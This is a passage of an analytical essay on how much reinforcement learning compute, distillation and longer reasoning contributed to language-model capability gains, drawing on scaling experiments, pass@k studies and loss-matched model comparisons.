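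Phi-4-reasoning borrowed RL in this way, and so did Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Nvidia trained partly on data from R1. DeepSeek-V3 is a more striking case because it isn't a reasoning model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that its post-training took 5,000 GPU hours and included distilling reasoning ability from R1-series models. If the teacher model took as many GPU hours to train as R1-Zero, it took 20 times as many as all of V3's own post-training.

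Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI suspects that xAI did something similar with Grok 3, because the version that doesn't reason at length also scored well on a mathematics competition. He infers this from only one score, but together with V3 it makes it more plausible that RL contributed to the rapid progress of ordinary models.

Some of the borrowing may be from closed developers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, of training on Claude's outputs. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax. Epoch AI estimates that these could have provided 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as it takes to distill R1.

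It is hard to say how much compute distillation saves, but Epoch AI guesses that it makes a developer's compute go several times further across a broad range of tasks, though less than ten times. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that was trained on a sixth as many tokens as the best open models of its size and beat them. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a model needs large-scale RL of its own to reason well in many different environments.

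### Teachers inside one company

DeepSeek-V4 shows how distillation can hide RL compute even when a company distills only from its own models. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists, each with its own supervised fine-tuning and RL in a field such as mathematics or coding. The final model then wrote its own answers, and at every token DeepSeek trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. This replaced the RL stage at the end of V3.2's training. A count that includes only RL in the final model's own training run would therefore record zero for this stage and leave out the RL used to train the specialists.

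For V3.2, DeepSeek also used large-scale RL to train specialist models, which covered six fields as well as writing and general questions. These specialists produced training data for the final model, which then went through thousands of RL steps of its own. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the 10% budget includes training the specialists. If the budget excludes it, RL's true share could be considerably higher.

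How to count a teacher model's compute depends on the question. An estimate of the compute needed to create one model from scratch should include the teacher's RL. A total for the whole AI industry should count the teacher only once, because if ten students learn from the same teacher, adding its full compute to each of them counts it ten times.

Open models' technical reports are a poor guide to how much RL closed developers used. OpenAI had no earlier reasoning model to copy when it developed o1, so it may have needed far more RL than a company that could train on another model's answers. DeepSeek blamed part of the gap between open and closed models on too little post-training compute, and xAI's chart for Grok 4 showed RL compute about equal to pretraining compute months before DeepSeek reported a ratio of 10%.

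However, closed developers can also distill from their own unreleased models. A released model might then have had very little RL itself, because most of the RL went into its unreleased teacher. So even if OpenAI or Anthropic published the RL compute for each model they release, the figures could leave out most of the RL that contributed to those models.

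## Experiments that vary reinforcement learning compute

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of RL compute, so researchers have measured it by training one pretrained model with increasing amounts of RL and testing it along the way. In these experiments, more RL compute improves scores, but the gains level off when the model and the set of problems are fixed. The total gain depends heavily on the base model and the training method.

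### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores rise with RL compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They called their final recipe ScaleRL, and described its progress with an S-shaped curve:

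pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours.
- R0 is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the steepness of the climb.

In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling was 64.5%, Cmid was about 10,900 hours and B was 1.7. By the formula, the model had made 12% of its total gain at 3,450 hours and 88% at 34,500. Going from 100,000 hours to a million would add only the last 2%. A tenfold increase in RL compute can therefore produce three quarters of the total gain or almost none of it, depending on where it starts. The invented example of growth accounting assumed that every tenfold increase added 6 points, which could hold only along part of such a curve.

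Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of this run and accurately predicted the second half. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, wrongly implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. They also used the first 16,000 hours of a larger model's run to predict its results at 45,000 hours, and the first 8,000 hours of several 16,000-hour runs to predict the second half of each.

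These tests are less demanding than they sound, because the fitted values imply that the models had already made about 90% of their total gain when the predictions began. The tests show that a run that has started to level off will continue to do so, but not that anyone can estimate the ceiling from the steep part of the curve. The result is still useful to know before paying for the second half of a run.

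In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line to the results against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended training to almost twice the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off.

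The ceiling also moves. Khatri and colleagues raised it by changing the size of the model, the length of its answers and the number of attempts per step:

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, answers up to 14,000 tokens, 768 attempts per step | 61.0% | 2,500 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,300 |
| 2,048 attempts per step | 64.5% | 10,900 |
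| Larger model (Meta's Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,200 |

Three repeats of the standard run suggest a margin of error of about 2 points for the performance ceiling. Longer answers and larger batches slowed the model's improvement at first but led to better performance in the end. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much RL compute.

### When more compute needs a better method

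Some changes raised the ceiling without extra compute. RL systems usually generate answers with one program and train the model with another, and because of rounding, the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Doing the final part of this calculation at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

The choice of training algorithm mattered too. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group and limits how far one update can move the model by ignoring tokens whose probabilities have already changed too much. CISPO, a newer method from MiniMax, caps the weight of such tokens but still learns from them. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this helps because a base model rarely produces the tokens that make up step-by-step reasoning, so training has to make them more likely.

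Other choices mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how the software averages over long and short attempts, how it scales advantages, and whether the chips that generate answers sit idle while others update the model. The line between these choices and those that change the ceiling isn't firm, though. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, nearly every version reached about the same ceiling, so a fix that adds 9 points to a weak recipe may add nothing to a strong one.

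According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the ScaleRL curve rose more than twice as steeply as the GRPO curve on comparable benchmarks. Ord had estimated from OpenAI's early charts that RL compute must grow 1,000,000-fold to match the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. If the slope doubled, the same step would take a 1,000-fold increase. Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues worked at much lower compute than o1 and o3, so the comparison can't provide a new estimate of the compute required. It does show that the gain from additional RL compute depends on the algorithm, and Epoch AI thinks it likely that developers have improved theirs since o3.

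The GRPO recipe also became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as too many answers were cut off at the length limit. In slides for the ICLR conference, Khatri and colleagues warned that training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low performance ceiling.

This example shows how hard it is to separate scaling up RL from improving it. A developer who goes from 6,000 hours to 100,000 increases an input about 17-fold, but the extra hours are useful only with a better method.

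The best recipe may differ between projects. Khatri and colleagues preferred CISPO partly because it was stable. Tang and colleagues compared four algorithms on a 104-billion-parameter model and found that CISPO learned fastest but was also the most likely to collapse. They kept its approach and added other safeguards. The results may differ because Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on examples of reasoning, while Tang and colleagues applied RL directly to a base model.

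### Other models, other tasks

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied model size more widely. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(share of problems failed) = −k × log(compute) + constant

The slope k measures how fast the model learns. It rises with the number of parameters N towards a limit, Kmax: k = Kmax / (1 + N0 / N), where Kmax and N0 are fitted constants. The benefit of size faded beyond 32 billion parameters. At low compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one, because a smaller model can be trained for more steps with the same FLOP. Unlike the curve in the ScaleRL study, the formula for performance has no ceiling below a perfect score, but the two can look alike over a limited range.

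Tan and colleagues also tested how many times RL can reuse the same problems. For a fixed amount of training, using each problem up to 25 times worked about as well as using more problems fewer times, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted. A shortage of new problems therefore needn't stop RL compute from growing at first, though low-quality problems still might.

Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, but barely helped with code or science and made the larger models worse at a logic puzzle. Cheng and colleagues found less consistent effects. After they trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, the models' scores moved in opposite directions on many unrelated tests. These results fit Ord's guess that RL's gains are narrow. A slope measured on mathematics therefore can't simply be applied to a broad index such as the ECI, particularly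 when commercial developers train on many kinds of task.

Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, predicted agents' Elo ratings in two video games with up to 100 times more compute. They calculated these ratings, which are also used in chess, by comparing agents' scores on the same game levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 220 to 240 Elo points. The games' ordinary scores were much harder to extrapolate, so the apparent returns to RL depend partly on the scale used to measure performance. This problem also affects the ECI. Zheng and colleagues doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment, because in one game the best model size sometimes fell as compute grew.

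The language-model experiments were also small. ScaleRL's longest run had 7,400 steps. If each step used 2,048 attempts of the maximum length, generation and training took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual counting rules. The lower rough estimate for o1 is seven times as much, and OpenAI then increased RL compute tenfold for o3. Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model, which scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after its first RL stage, compared with 71.2% for the 104-billion-parameter model. But this comparison shows the benefit of a larger base model rather than the effect of more RL.

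### Does RL create abilities or draw them out?

Because a model in RL learns from successes that it happens to produce, RL may only make it more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

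*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version within 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the reasoning that the RL models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes good reasoning more likely without adding new reasoning, and that it can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, whereas distillation can widen it.

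One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may get the right answer for the wrong reasons. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand on hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered, and the RL model for 23 of 25. This is some evidence against the objection, but the sample is small. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports that RL then helps at every k (the number of attempts). Luck is a weaker explanation for the results on code, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

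Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives mixed support. Short RL mainly taught a model to format its answers correctly, but 2,000 more steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under scoring that ignored format. However, the paper also examined 29 problems that another small model got right only after RL, and the base version solved all of them within 64 attempts. This is weak evidence about hard problems, because the base version solved these on 23.5% of single attempts.

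Experiments in 2026 explain much of the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. RL made some of them solvable, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve a larger number of other problems, so the gains did not show in the total. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on easier problems could lower it.

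Cheng and colleagues also found that RL could raise or lower success over many attempts. Most often, as Yue and colleagues had reported, it improved first attempts but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics instead raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding some coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of change on a coding benchmark.

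The chess experiments show the effects of RL in more detail, because the possible moves are known. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles it often raised correct moves with an initial probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-parameter model first widened the range of problems it could solve, then became more reliable within that range over a longer period.

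The strongest case that RL creates new abilities comes from agents that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the RL agent's lead over its base model grew as the number of attempts rose, the opposite of the usual result in mathematics. The improvement came mainly from how the agent combined the information it retrieved, and the paper attributes this improvement to RL favouring strategies that the base model already had.

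A model can gain an ability by reweighting old strategies. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL on shorter tasks raises its success rate at each step to 90%, it will complete the whole task 12% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but before RL it completed the whole task too rarely for any realistic number of attempts to reveal the ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RL builds complex reasoning by improving simpler skills the model can already sometimes use.

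A sharp line between creating and eliciting abilities therefore seems hard to defend. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a success was impossible, and Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that reweighting alone can either widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves. They also found that after RL, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per problem, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. Those strategies might have appeared in a larger sample.

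The evidence shows that RL can sometimes extend what a model can practically do. It also suggests that ordinary RL on mathematics often makes a model more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Other methods may overcome this, but some rely on outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 across three model families, but in its method a teacher guides the model on problems near or beyond its limit. Part of the new ability may therefore come from the teacher, as in distillation.

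### Why elicitation still counts as an input

Whether RL creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable matters less for explaining the acceleration after 2024 than it may seem. Capability indexes mostly measure whether a model succeeds on an ordinary attempt, so if RL raises that chance from 1% to 60%, the score rises in either case. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can identify the correct attempt. RL compute therefore deserves a separate term in accounts of the acceleration on either view.

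The two views differ more about what happens as RL compute grows. If RL mainly draws out abilities that the base model gained in pretraining, there is a limited amount to draw out. RL's weight would be high at first and fall towards zero as developers approached that limit, until they trained a better base model. If RL can keep combining simple skills to do longer and harder tasks, its weight could stay high for much longer, provided developers keep finding suitable tasks.

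In both cases, the gain from RL still depends on the base model. Shen and colleagues found that a base model's pretraining loss predicted its chess score after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of RL. They then trained a one-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and tested 14 versions, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. The versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it.

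## Comparisons of models built on similar pretraining

RL does more for a better base model, so the fairest comparisons are between released models whose base models are about equally good. Outsiders had to guess which models these were until *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan replied twelve days later with Anthropic's curve. Several models have almost the same loss but very different capability scores. Most of the difference probably comes from what developers did after pretraining, which makes these comparisons the closest thing to a natural experiment on RL.

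### What the loss curves measure

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over every token in a text. At a loss of 0.90, the model gives the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 41%, compared with about 37% at a loss of 0.99.

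OpenAI tested 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The slow period covers all of 2024 and 2025, when capability scores rose faster. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on Epoch's capability index. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress over those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

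That conclusion depends on a narrow measurement. The sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and contains only code, so a base model could have improved at other things without its loss on this sample falling. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole file, but one cuts it into 100 tokens and the other into 120. If the first has a loss of 0.90 per token, the second has a loss of 0.75, although both predict the file equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 is therefore less reliable than comparisons among GPT-4o and the reasoning models that followed it.

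Loss values from different companies can't be compared. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), each company tests on its own data and reports the result in its own units. A loss of 0.8 at Anthropic could be better or worse than 0.9 at OpenAI, and only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index combined nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic uses the same method but adds its own benchmarks, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains. The table combines the figures in Faisal's account and in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) with Epoch AI's public scores.

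| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), or "3.6" | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

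Loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points on Anthropic's index and 18 on Epoch's. OpenAI made this gain in eleven months; at the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year, it would have taken three years or more. GPT-4.5 predicts code clearly better than o3 but scores about 10 points lower. Kaplan therefore treats loss as a rough lower limit on a model's capability, not an upper one.

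The Claude models gained 10 to 12 points in eight months at nearly constant loss. The first 3 or 4 points came with the October 2024 version, before Anthropic had released a reasoning model. Some of the improvement after pretraining evidently didn't require long reasoning, although it may have involved RL.

Equal loss is consistent with SemiAnalysis's report that o1 and o3 were both built on GPT-4o, but it doesn't prove that they share a base, and Epoch AI earlier thought o3 might have started from GPT-4.1. Developers can also change the loss by altering the mix of training text or the format of the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity. More realistically, if OpenAI had added mathematical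 reasoning to the last part of o3's pretraining, its loss on a code test might barely change.

### Ten times the RL at the same loss

The step from o1 to o3 is especially useful because outsiders know how much RL compute grew. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3, the loss stayed about the same, and the score rose by 6.5 points on Anthropic's index or 4.4 on Epoch's. Growth accounting requires an estimate of how much a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score, which the earlier hypothetical example assumed was 6 points.

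The true effect of the extra compute was probably smaller, because OpenAI had four more months to find better tasks and algorithms, and o3 may have used more compute to answer the benchmark questions. Epoch's 90% intervals for the two models are 140.9 to 143.7 and 145.3 to 148.5, so the gap could plausibly be as small as 2 points or as large as 8.

The earlier step, from GPT-4o to o1, raised scores roughly two to three times as much, by 15.5 points on Anthropic's index and about 14 on Epoch's. That step combined the introduction of reasoning training with a great deal of scaling, since OpenAI's launch chart shows o1's mathematics score rising over a 1,000-fold increase in compute during its own training. Comparing the two steps therefore does not separate the effect of discovering reasoning training from the effect of scaling it up.

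### How much pretraining would have matched o1?

Epoch AI calculated its compute-equivalent gain for o1, the factor by which GPT-4o's pretraining compute would have had to grow, in four steps for each benchmark:

1. Collect the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for any amount of pretraining compute.
3. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches o1's score.
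4. Divide that amount by GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the estimate was about 9. Epoch made similar estimates for two sets of mathematics problems and for the step from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central figure of about 10. They varied greatly by benchmark. With up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, Claude 3.7's gain was four times as high on a mock AIME as on GPQA.

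On these benchmarks, a tenfold gain is plausibly larger than the gain from either the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, or mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. But the benchmarks consist of science and mathematics problems with definite answers, where reasoning models do best. The Transformer improved the prediction of text in general, which RL doesn't improve at all, so the comparison is useful for a sense of scale but not for ranking the inventions.

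Epoch thinks the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. If o1 used the full 20% more and the ninefold estimate is right, pretraining alone would have needed 7.5 times o1's total training compute to match its GPQA score. The increase in total training compute, including RL, would therefore explain almost none of the gain.

The ninefold figure could be too low or too high. OpenAI's newer GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. It therefore overstates the benefit of extra pretraining compute and understates how much would be needed to match o1's score. However, o1 also scored higher because it thought for longer during the test, and the calculation counts that gain as an effect of reasoning training, which pushes the figure up. Epoch calls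 the estimates highly uncertain. The pretraining runs equivalent to the largest gains are hypothetical, because there isn't enough text for them.

GPT-4.5, which actually received extra pretraining, supports the same conclusion. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. If every further fall of 0.028 added 10 points, a model without reasoning training would need a loss of about 0.86 to match o1 and 0.84 to match o3. At the rate loss was falling before 2026, getting there from GPT-4o would have taken about two years for o1's level and three for o3's.

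This conversion is rough. Some of GPT-4.5's 10-point gain may have come from better post-training, in which case the required losses would be even lower. The number of points gained for a given drop in loss also doesn't look stable. Mowshowitz's comparisons put GPT-5.2 near GPT-4's loss and GPT-5.5 near GPT-4.5's, so the drop in loss was about the same for both pairs, yet Epoch's index rose by only 5.4 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

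Reasoning models also scored higher on most of the other benchmarks Epoch examined. Scores showed essentially no gain on about 10% of these benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the rest. Reasoning helped very little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. How easily answers can be checked probably explains only part of this pattern, since several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers.

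### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

DeepSeek published the cost of R1's RL, so a fuller calculation is possible for its models. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model and released it 25 days after V3. Epoch AI gives V3 133.1 points and R1 139.7. At 6 points a year, the 6.6-point gap would represent about 13 months of progress.

R1's RL and related training took 5.5% as much chip time as V3's pretraining and used well under 1% as many FLOP. If ten times as much total compute adds 10 points, as in the invented example, a 5.5% increase would explain 0.2 points and a 1% increase less than 0.05. Counting RL compute in the total would therefore leave almost the entire gain unexplained.

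The 90% intervals run from 128.6 to 135.6 for V3 and from 137.3 to 140.8 for R1. They don't overlap, so R1 is very probably better, but the gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points.

The gap between V3's and R1's scores is also an imperfect measure of the benefit of reasoning RL, even though the two models share a base. V3's training drew partly on an R1-series model, which Epoch AI identifies as an earlier version of R1 built on DeepSeek-V2.5. V3's score therefore already included some of the benefit of reasoning RL, which makes the gap too small. R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning on selected examples, which makes the gap too large as a measure of RL alone. Epoch didn't calculate a compute-equivalent gain for the pair, partly for these reasons and partly because it had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve.

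An updated V3 from March 2025 scored 137.1, 60% of the way from the original V3 to R1. If DeepSeek changed only the post-training, an ordinary model could gain much of what R1 had gained. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 146.5 in December 2025, 6.7 points above R1. Its post-training used about twice as much compute, relative to pretraining, as R1's 5.5%. The two roughly equal amounts of compute accompanied gains of similar size, but the second gain took more than ten months, and V3.2 also had some additional pretraining, a new attention design and specialist teachers.

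### Smaller gaps and a difference in timing

The gain varies among other pairs in Epoch's data. Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the one that reasons at length scored 5.7 points higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 5.5 points higher than the original Kimi K2, released four months earlier. The "Thinking" version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in January 2025, scored only 1 point higher than the ordinary version from a month earlier, well within the margin of error.

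All of these gaps are much smaller than the one between GPT-4o and o1. One likely reason is that by 2025 ordinary models had already absorbed some reasoning training, as V3 had. GPT-4o is a better baseline for measuring the full effect of reasoning training because no public reasoning model existed for it to learn from when OpenAI released it in May 2024.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how quickly scores rise among all open reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, instead of comparing chosen pairs. Their index scores rose 52% as fast as the record for open models in the reasoning era, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data, which partly answers the worry that OpenAI tested only on code.

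For open models, roughly half the progress came with better base models, whereas at OpenAI almost none did until 2026. These findings are compatible because OpenAI apparently kept reusing a base model about as good as GPT-4o, while open developers were still catching up in pretraining. Ivanov thinks the 52% figure may not apply to closed companies.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's alone, and that Anthropic's scores did not speed up that year but began rising roughly twice as fast in late 2025. Epoch's data fit this fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

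nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning RL may simply have reached Anthropic later. If so, each company sped up when it scaled up RL, which is what one would expect if RL was the cause. The difficulty is that Anthropic's first reasoning model came out in February 2025, in the middle of its slower period, and nobody outside the company knows when its RL compute grew most. METR's assessment offers a competing explanation for the later acceleration, that AI had begun to do much of Anthropic's research.

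### What else changed after pretraining

Matching models by loss largely removes better pretraining as an explanation, but developers changed several other things at the same time:

- RL compute rose, usually by an unknown amount.
- The training data improved. A new set of problems or a stricter grader can make the same amount of RL more productive, and companies rarely describe either.
- Developers added supervised fine-tuning, often on reasoning written by another model, as Microsoft did for Phi-4-reasoning.
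- The models wrote longer answers. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with its extended thinking switched off.

Outside researchers cannot easily isolate the effects of fine-tuning and better data, because each released model has only one training history. They can study the effect of longer answers more easily, by running the same model with different limits on the length of its reasoning.

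## Separating the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking

Figures for training compute leave out the inference compute that a reasoning model uses each time it answers. A developer can raise a model's score without more training by letting it write more, so some of the gain that seems to come from RL may come from extra inference compute. Longer answers add to the cost of every run, whereas RL is a one-time expense for the developer.

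### How much of the first jump needed longer answers

In October 2025 Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to divide the gain between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord assumed that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added, and worked as follows:

1. Plot Claude 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, using several limits on its thinking. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line.
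2. Use the line to find the score Claude 3.7 would get if it wrote only as much as the older model.
3. Subtract the older model's actual score. The difference is the gain from training at equal length.
4. Attribute the rest of the rise to longer thinking.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
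| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers.

Epoch AI had earlier used the same two models and found a roughly even split. It credited training with the whole difference between the older model and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking switched off. Even then, though, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as much as the older model. Ord's line for MATH rises about 19 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, so that extra length would be worth 6 to 9 points. Crediting those points to training would raise its share from 18% to somewhere between 34% and 44%, which accounts for much of the disagreement. (Epoch AI also measured the gains in equivalent pretraining compute instead of points.)

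This comparison covers only one pair of models on three tests that suit reasoning. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two versions, some of the gain at equal length didn't come from RL, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion.

### The two slopes in OpenAI's chart

Later that month Ord asked what would happen as developers used more RL. He estimated that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, based on two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each chart covers about a 100-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. AIME scores rose by about 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute and by 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Ten times more RL compute therefore gives about the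 same gain as three times more inference compute, since three is roughly the square root of ten.

Ord checked the RL slope against OpenAI's launch chart for o3, where the score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 15.5 points per increase. This is close to the original slope, but three of the four increases are from the training of o1, so the chart adds only one new tenfold increase to the original evidence.

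The other check compares how many tokens models need to reach the same score. Since o3 had ten times as much RL compute as o1, the rule implies that o1 should need about three times as many tokens, and Ord found that it did. The similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 isn't a test of the rule, because Ord inferred GPT-5's RL compute from that gap. Better tasks or algorithms may also have produced part of o3's threefold saving.

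Models also usually learn to write more during RL. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming and tested it at intervals. Its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens it wrote. Unless OpenAI held answer length fixed, the RL panel for o1 includes gains from longer thinking, and the effect of RL at a fixed length is even smaller than Ord's slope suggests.

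Longer answers also increase the compute needed for each RL training step. Once answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, a training step in Zhang and colleagues' project took around four hours on 256 A100 chips. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, the growth in answer length alone would halve the slope of scores against the logarithm of compute. The slope could then improve once answers stopped getting longer.

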